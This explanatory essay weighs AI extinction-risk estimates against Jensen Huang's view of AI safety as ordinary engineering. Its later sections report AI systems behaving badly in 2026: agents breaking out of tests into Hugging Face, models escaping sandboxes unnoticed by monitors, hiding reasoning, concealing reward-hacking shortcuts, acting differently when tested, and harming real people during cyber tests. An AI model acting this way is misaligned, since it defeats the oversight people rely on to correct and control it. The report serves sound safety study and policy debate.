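A forecasting tournament gives participants time, opponents and a reason to be accurate, whereas survey respondents may spend only a minute on a question about the end of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran in 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

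The tournament lasted four months, and Hadshar explains that its four stages rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read what other teams had written. If the two groups disagreed only because each knew things the other did not, this process should have brought their forecasts closer together.

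The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters put the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at about 2%, and the AI experts put it at 12%.

There are decent reasons to side with either group. Superforecasters have a proven record, although mostly on questions about elections, wars and prices that were settled within a year or two. The experts know more about AI, but many people enter the field of AI risk because they already think the risk is high, so the experts' estimate may partly reflect who chose that career.

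The institute has since scored some of the tournament's shorter-term questions, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

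The experts were less wrong, so the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk deserves less trust than their reputation suggests. But this justifies only a limited correction. If a forecaster had given dangerously capable AI only a 20% chance of arriving this century and now regards it as certain, their estimate of catastrophe should rise fivefold, other things being equal, from 0.38% to 1.9%. The rest of the gap between the two groups is about whether people could control such a system, and a mathematics contest provides little evidence on that.

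The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, 2026). This fits the pattern of experts expecting progress later than it comes, though one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Even so, Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions AI lab heads were making about superintelligence.

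The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap between the groups. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

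These results aren't estimates of p(doom), because a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful. 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. A forecaster can consistently expect a good outcome and still give a disastrous one a probability of a few per cent, though Huang tends to treat optimism about AI and worry about catastrophe as the views of opposing camps.

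### Individual guesses

Most of the figures that make headlines are individual people's estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a selection, ranging from Yann LeCun's less than 0.01% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gives 20%, Amodei 10% to 25%, and Yudkowsky more than 95%. The paper concludes that so much concern among knowledgeable people deserves attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction".

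A list of p(doom) estimates deserves attention, but its average would be misleading because people who are alarmed have more reason to publish a number than people who find the question silly. The definitions also differ, as the paper notes. It lists 46% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2023, Christiano gave that figure as the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of most people dying within those ten years at 20%. Someone could quote any of the three as his p(doom).

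Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made the guess that set off the arguments of September 2026. He wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) notes that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. At about the same time, Christiano wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano gave no number, so his estimate cannot be compared with Hubinger's or anyone else's.

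*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and "adds a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim". This criticism is fair, since Hubinger's post contained no calculation. But a few lines later the article changes his "next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four and makes the claim far more extreme. People who repeat these estimates often omit or change the deadline, and so do people who criticise them.

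Hinton has been franker than most about the basis for his estimate. In a CBS interview described in Nolan's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance of AI taking control at "10% to 20%" and called this a "wild guess". He was more confident that the probability is above 1% and below 99%, and said that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". Not all of them do, since LeCun's estimate is a hundredth of Hinton's 1% minimum and Yampolskiy's is above 99%.

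### A calculation in six steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Showing these steps makes his estimate easier to argue with.

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people and the world would help them: 65%.
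2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars: 65%.
5. The problem will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
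6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The first four steps roughly follow the argument about goals and incentives that Wiener and others developed. Because each probability already takes the earlier premises for granted, Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A reader might accept every premise except the third, thinking that engineers will probably find safe systems about as easy to build as unsafe ones. Lowering that premise's probability from 40% to 10% reduces the total in proportion, to about 1.3%. Someone with Huang's confidence in engineering might also lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises and end up with a tiny total. But the total is exactly zero only if at least one premise has a probability of zero, so a person who says there is no chance of catastrophe should be able to say which premise is impossible.

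In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, doubling his estimate in about a year. Small changes to the premises can have that effect because their probabilities are multiplied together. For example, the total passes 10% if the first five premises rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. Few people could explain why they believe one of those premises at 46% and not at 40%, and these small uncertainties compound in the total.

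People also disagree about the inputs by far more than that. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, and the reviewers' own totals ranged from well below 0.001% to more than 77%. Nate Soares, who gave the high figure, and other pessimists object to the method itself. They argue that splitting an event into many steps lowers the total because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith's total also covers only power-seeking AI, so it excludes, for example, people deliberately using AI to build weapons. A sceptic could instead object that the third premise reduces most of the dispute about alignment to a single number.

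The calculation is still more useful than a bare 5% or Hinton's "10% to 20%", because people can see which premise they disagree about and use evidence to revise the probability of that premise. AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics raises the probability of the first premise. A reliable way of detecting hidden goals would lower the probability of the third.

### Huang and Hinton on the guess

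Huang's objections to such estimates changed over 2026. In the spring, Ma reported that Huang had called the conclusion "ridiculous". By September he was criticizing the method, telling Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". According to Dina, he added, "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that."

Huang is right that the 10% figure is not a measurement, and Hinton agrees with him. As Scribner points out, Hinton had told CNN in August that there is not enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. The two disagree about what people should do when nobody can measure a risk. Hinton compares humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who ought to worry unless the grown animal is very unlikely to turn on its owner. He thus places the burden of proof on those who say AI is safe, while Huang places it on those who give the warning.

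At the Milken Institute in May, Becky Quick quoted Hinton to Huang as giving a 20% to 30% chance that AI ends human existence, which is higher than the range Hinton usually gives. She asked whether Hinton was completely wrong, so that there was no chance, or "just wrong in his percentages". According to the Milken Institute's transcript, *Leading in the Age of AI*, Huang replied that Hinton was "completely wrong" if he thought that smart people were not trying to stop it. Huang gave no number and did not say whether the chance was zero.

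In his answer, Huang argued that forecasters ignore the people working to prevent the disaster. Some may, but an estimate of whether something will happen should already allow for attempts to stop it, and Carlsmith's fifth premise, for one, depends on how well people would fight back. Huang also said that ten times as many people are working to keep AI safe and reliable as are trying to make it smarter. Four months later he told Klein that most labs put 80% of their effort into capability. He may have been counting different things, since his ten-to-one figure included everyone who makes AI products accurate and useful. But if the figure for the labs is closer to the truth, the reassurance he gave Quick is much weaker.

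### What "0% chance" claims

Hong reports that Huang gave a "0% chance" for 2030 in a CBS interview in September. Dina sees this as a different kind of claim from his earlier ones, because saying that a prediction has no scientific basis is a comment on the evidence, while 0% is itself a prediction. Huang's figure has no more published research behind it than Hinton's does. If there is too little evidence to justify 10%, the same is true of zero.

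Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10% to 20% are not directly comparable, because Huang was talking about a little over four years and Hinton gave no deadline. One rough way to compare estimates over different periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability of P over T years then implies a probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T) over a shorter period of t years. For Hubinger's 10% in ten years, the probability between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%.

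| Estimate | As stated | Share up to the end of 2030, at a constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% within a decade | more than 4.4% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% within 100 years | 0.2% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 (median) | 3% by 2100 | 0.2% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% |

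The tournament's figures are for extinction alone, while Carlsmith and the survey also count permanent disempowerment. The assumption of a constant risk is also crude. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable, so less of the risk should fall in the next few years. The tournament offers a check, because its participants also forecast extinction from AI by 2030 directly. The superforecasters' median was about one in a million and the AI experts' was about 0.02%, both well below the figures in the table. But they made those forecasts in 2022 and underestimated how fast AI would improve.

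Every estimate in the table except Hubinger's rounds to 0%. If Huang meant that the risk is too small to worry about before 2030, he roughly agreed with what the typical researcher's answer implies and contradicted only the people who expect dangerous AI very soon, some of whom build AI themselves.

No evidence can raise a probability of literally zero. Someone who updates a probability on new evidence multiplies the odds by how strongly the evidence favours one side, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person who really gave the risk no chance would have no reason to reconsider even after watching an AI system seize control of a power grid. Huang clearly doesn't hold that view, since he has said that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down. Dina observes that the labs themselves do not use zero, since they publish risk estimates and the capability levels at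 which they would add safeguards, which are tools for acting under uncertainty.

Huang's forecast for 2030 will presumably turn out to be right, but that will be very weak evidence that he judged the risk correctly. Someone who put the risk at 4.4% would also have given the world a 95.6% chance of surviving, so survival would favour Huang's forecast over theirs by a factor of only about 1.05.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

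In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against using these estimates in government. They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who does not already share it.

An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because there are records of many similar houses, some of which have burned. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no such reference class. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and comparisons with the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution are so loose that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among them. Some risks can be estimated from theory instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from a large asteroid using orbits and the laws of motion, although nobody has recorded such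 an impact. But there is no accepted theory of how AI systems will behave when they are more capable than people. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

Superforecasters also rely on judgement, but they are trusted because their past forecasts were accurate. A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to very unlikely events, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster in a long series of unrelated rare disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of them happens, it takes about 300 questions before the record favours the lower forecaster by 20 to 1. Human extinction is a single question, and nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

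Most of this is hard to dispute, and it counts against Huang's zero as much as against Hubinger's 10%. AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess. When officials decide whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it, they are already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be, and Grace thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and recommends more careful analysis over acting on the exact figures. She adds that the surveys are useful even if the forecasts are inaccurate, because they show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny.

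Suppose a safety rule costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the rule would remove a fraction r of the risk. The rule is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is greater than C ÷ (r × L). If the rule costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, and the catastrophe is valued at only $100 trillion, about one year of the world's output, the threshold is 0.1%. An official who rejects this rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if the official has never mentioned a probability. The researchers' 5%, Carlsmith's 5% and even the superforecasters' 0.38% are all above the threshold, so the rule is worth having under any of these estimates.

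If a rule costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 10%, and the decision depends on whether one believes Hubinger or the median researcher. No survey or tournament can settle that. The calculation also depends on a second guess, the value of r. A badly designed rule might remove no risk at all, or increase it, for instance by driving the work to less careful companies. Valuing the catastrophe at much more than a year's output, which seems reasonable if everyone dies, also lowers the threshold, and with a high enough value almost any probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to worry about that. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's feeling that the probability is 10% doesn't meet that standard.

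They recommend favoring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the existential risk were negligible. People who defend rough estimates want to use them in much the same way. A duty to report serious incidents could pass that test, because it would impose little burden and would also help against fraud and hacking. A long halt to all frontier training would fail it, because the burden would be enormous and the case for it depends on the risk being near the top of the range.

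## Whether AI safety is an ordinary engineering problem

Huang most needs to refute the third of Carlsmith's six premises, that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Engineers have made AI safer in ways that outsiders can measure. But unlike aircraft engineers, they still don't understand how the parts of their systems fail, and they lack good reason to think a system will behave in use as it did in testing.

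### Huang's case

At the Milken Institute in May 2026, Huang told Becky Quick that making AI safe is "no different than making an airplane safe". Engineers install backup systems, several kinds of sensor, and guardrails that limit what a system will say or do. Nobody can foresee every malfunction, he said, so companies have to "try it out in the marketplace", which he called "unfortunate but true". People still get chatbots to do things they shouldn't, and the company fixes the flaw each time.

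Quick objected that an aeroplane "can't decide to fly itself into the ground". Huang returned to the subject of guardrails, but he gave Klein a fuller answer in September. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of that interview, reports him saying that AI has no willpower, only electrical power. He argued that programmers have talked for decades about "spawning" and "killing" processes on a computer without thinking a process was a person, and that renaming the process an "agent" doesn't change what it is.

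Huang is right to object to words like "willpower", but a system can do harm without a will, just as a chess program can win without one. Huang accepts this much: when he explained why OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, he said that an agent optimises for its reward and will take the most direct path if people define its goal incompletely. Wiener gave the same warning in 1960.

They disagree about how hard the fault is to fix. According to Dina's summary, Huang described alignment to Klein as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. That works for the ways engineers have thought of, but a more capable system can find more ways, so engineers have more to rule out as the system improves.

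When Quick asked Huang about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, Huang said the defence against it was "an abundance of cheap force". Companies would run swarms of inexpensive open models that detect intruders, as white blood cells do. He argued that an attacker has to choose a front door, and that there are far more doors and defenders than attackers.

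Open models are good enough for this to be a serious proposal. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, attackers can download the same models. Many companies also run the same software, so one newly discovered flaw may expose thousands of them at once. And for those four to seven months, the best-equipped attacker could have a better model than the swarm. A head start would help defenders, and the US government hoped to give them one when, as Quick mentioned, it favoured keeping Mythos within a small group of users.

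### What developers know about their models

"We know how it's built," Huang told Quick. If the industry did not, he asked, how could it keep making AI better?

People have often improved things they did not understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. They could do this because they knew which plants they had crossed and could see the harvest. AI developers are in a similar position, though they have much better records. They choose the data and the design of the neural network. A training program then repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Developers can look up every parameter, but they usually can't explain why the parameters together produce a particular answer.

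Interpretability research tries to find out how a model produces its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the calculations inside one of the company's smaller models. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the word "rabbit", which would end that line, was already active inside it. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This is real understanding, because they could change the result in a way that made sense.

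The same work shows why asking a model to explain itself is not enough. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of the calculation.

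A partial understanding can still be useful for safety. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. This supports Huang's argument to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas developers checking a new model don't know whether there is. A sponsor's message in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang* describes a public challenge with hidden behaviours in three models, in which nobody found all three. An advertisement is weak evidence, but it suggests that the three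 teams' success was not guaranteed.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the field can provide a guarantee. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that interpretability can be one useful layer of defence among several, since researchers cannot know what their tools have missed.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* illustrates how much developers still learn about a model after they have trained it. A model such as Gemini is trained in stages. It first learns to predict a vast amount of text, then copies examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then learns by trial and error from rewards. The team found that the first two stages seemed to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, which it had not expected. It warned that this might not hold for other models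 or for later versions of Gemini.

Huang could fairly point out that the team asked a question about its own product, ran an experiment and got an answer, as engineers do. But an aircraft maker's engineers would already know which part of the aeroplane produces the lift. "We know how it's built" is true of the process that produces an AI system, but developers so far understand only a small part of the system itself.

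### How many people work on safety

In his ten-to-one claim in May, Huang counted everyone who keeps AI "guardrailed and safe and not hallucinating and producing useful work", which describes most people at a software company. In September he told Klein that 80% of the labs' effort goes into capability, which suggests the opposite, but accounts of this remark differ. Dina reports that Nvidia puts about 80% of its own effort into verification and 20% into design, and that Huang expects the labs' balance to flip. 董, whose transcript is an AI-assisted translation, adds that the labs' other 20% goes to safety evaluation, and says that the ratio *needs* to flip gradually. Dina's version is a forecast, while 董's is a criticism, and 冷眸's account is closer to 董's.

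A ratio of ten to one in favour of safety is 40 times a ratio of four to one against it. Neither Dina nor 董 gives a source for the September figure other than Huang.

Published counts of safety researchers are far lower than either figure suggests. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. Grace's team found about 20,000 researchers who had published in just six leading venues. For McAleese's 600 to outnumber the people making AI smarter by ten to one, there could be only 60 such people. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research papers were on safety.

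These counts are narrow. McAleese counted people whose jobs are described as AI safety, which leaves out many security engineers and people who test chatbots for everyday errors. The field has probably grown since. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, safety researchers would still be a minority.

Even 20% may be too high. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

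Huang's comparison with Nvidia has implications he may not have intended. Chip designers spend so much on verification because they can't patch a transistor after it is made. Intel learned this in 1994, when a division error in its Pentium chip led to a recall that cost $475 million. Chip designers can also check a design against an exact specification of what the chip should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose AI system. And getting a product right before release is the opposite of trying it out in the marketplace. For AI failures that nobody could reverse, the chip is a better model than the aircraft, and it calls for much more caution.

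### What tests of current systems have found

Guardrails have improved, as Huang says. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) try to find "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, says that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Needing several hours of expert work will stop a casual user, but probably not a government. The press release also says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. It is based on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

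These rules mostly protect against people who misuse a model. To catch a model that misbehaves on its own, developers rely heavily on monitoring, typically by having one AI system review what another does. In January, Huang expected millions of AI systems to monitor any one of them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), however, describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness as poorly understood.

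AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Some of the tests concern the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which may let a monitor spot trouble before the model acts. The monitor has less to read if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems rated by how long they would take a strong student competitor. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working. The best earlier model managed about six minutes.

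AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but even the newer ones struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for another new model, which AISI identified only by a code name.

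The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measures how well monitoring would work if people needed it, not how often Anthropic's agents escape from their users in practice. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it is getting less effective as models improve, and AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

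Developers can also damage a monitoring tool by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that was supposed to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, or ways to get credit for a task without properly doing it. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like progress. But the training had taught the model to keep quiet about its shortcuts, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

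Huang and his critics can both cite this case in support of their views. Google's engineers noticed the fault, worked out what had caused it and told their competitors, which is how a mature engineering industry ought to behave. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. But the obvious repair was to penalise bad behaviour wherever it showed, and this hid the problem instead of removing it, so anyone looking only at the 61% would have thought the model was safer.

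### The breaches of 2026

Huang told Klein that the Hugging Face incident exposed two engineering problems, containment and alignment, and that containment should come first. His rule for a lab that hasn't solved them was "Don't ship the product."

Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not shipped the agents. They escaped during a test, so a rule about releasing products would have made no difference. Huang then extended the rule to labs. He said engineers should find the root cause, fix it and change their procedures, but if a lab really cannot contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He promised that Nvidia would close if it ever lost control of its technology.

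This position is stricter than Huang's reputation suggests. Someone who thinks the labs have already lost control could accept his rule and conclude that they should close now. The rule leaves open who decides that a lab can't contain its work. Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who said that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody forces a company to release something untested. That's true, but a lab that is competing hard is also the party most likely to persuade itself that its sandbox is good enough. Huang's support for outside auditors partly answers this problem. According to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), he suggested on the All-In stage that month that they be modelled on financial auditors.

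Nvidia's answer is the Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts. Hong explains that OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments that restrict their access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agents from separate Nvidia chips and can stop one within milliseconds if it tries to cross its boundary. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had been using it in their tests. Nvidia sells the chips that Sentry runs on and, according to 董, bought Hugging Face in 2026 for about $12 billion. Still, the claim is plausible, because keeping a program away from networks it doesn't need is an old and effective idea, and a monitor on separate hardware is harder to tamper with than one on the same machine.

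Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that containment is not enough, because people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, as when a bank's agent that is allowed to move money sends it to the wrong place. Stricter confinement would help, but it would also make agents less useful to the companies that buy them to get things done.

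AISI also had an incident while testing agents' hacking ability. It had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute published a report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

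This is the best example of what Huang has in mind, because a public body admitted a failure and fixed the causes it had found within weeks. But the people involved specialized in this danger and still had to learn about it from an accident.

### Where the aircraft comparison holds

Most AI failures, like most aircraft faults, are frequent, limited and visible, so people can correct them. When a chatbot invents a court case or a coding agent deletes the wrong files, somebody complains and the company changes the product. A company that sells something unsafe also faces civil and possibly criminal liability, as Huang told Klein. His optimism is reasonable for failures of this kind, which make up nearly everything that has gone wrong with AI so far. Rare and very large failures are harder to deal with, and AI engineers cannot yet copy the way aircraft engineers handle them.

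American regulators expect catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could demonstrate this by flying. A test of n hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Demonstrating the required rate would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

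Engineers can calculate the risk of a rare failure if they know how often the parts fail and have good reason to believe that one failure does not cause another. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Interpretability research has not yet provided anything like this for a language model, so developers have to rely on testing. A million successful trials would show that a disaster happens in fewer than about three in a million uses. If a billion people each used the product once, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 disasters.

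The same arithmetic limits what many monitors can catch. If one monitor misses 10% of bad actions, three independent monitors should together miss only 0.1%. But if all of them share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad actions, they will miss at least 5%, however many there are. Monitors trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and identical copies of one model certainly do, so Huang's millions of monitors may catch no more than a handful of different ones would.

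Testing also assumes that a product behaves in the test as it will in use. An AI model, unlike an aeroplane, may recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train two models out of covert behaviour, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needed. In one of them, OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert behaviour across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

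Other industries have had this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor systems in real use as well as in tests, but AISI found that the ability to do this is weakening. Developers know about the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model might recognise tests and deliberately underperform in them. Investigators could ask Volkswagen's engineers what their software did, but an AI model's developers may not know what the model is doing.

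Aviation became safe largely because people investigated crashes. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. This caused two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. This is the process Huang describes, and it did make the plane safer. But most regulators acted only after the second crash, and the process depended on having investigators to study the wreckage and a fleet that regulators could ground. If an AI failure permanently disempowered humanity, nobody would be able to investigate it.

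Smaller AI accidents can teach useful lessons about a large one if they resemble it, and the breaches of 2026 may have taught some. But the open models that Huang favours are harder to withdraw after an accident than a plane, which a regulator can order airlines to stop flying, because nobody can recall a model from every computer that has downloaded it.

### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of the engineering argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean something like electricity, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish the invention of an AI method from its use in products and from organisations' slow adaptation to it. Adoption, they argue, is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm, which gives people time to find faults. One of their examples is a widely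 used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

They also distinguish between what a system can do and what people give it the power to do. A very capable system cannot empty a bank account it has no access to. They would therefore put most defences outside the model by limiting its access to what the task requires, keeping auditable records, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They doubt that a perfectly aligned model is possible, because a model often lacks the context to tell right from wrong. The same persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud. They consider deception by AI important, but still regard it as an engineering problem.

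This argument is stronger than Huang's because it does not require anyone to know how a model works. Banks use passwords, spending limits and a second signature on large payments to control what employees can do, without understanding their brains.

Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research, which a lab can do without the rest of the economy adopting AI. Huang plays down this possibility. He told Klein that computers have always helped to design better computers, and that a company would still put each new version through a release process.

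The events of 2026 favour the reply on one point. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offered no protection against the agents that attacked Hugging Face or those that AISI was testing, which had not yet spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the testers had given the agents too much access and quickly corrected this once they saw the consequences. That answer is fair, provided that people can recover from the first serious mistake and that outside controls keep working on more capable systems. AISI's sandbox results are a reason to doubt the second condition, although the 45% escape rate came from a simulated sandbox that was the weakest it tried.

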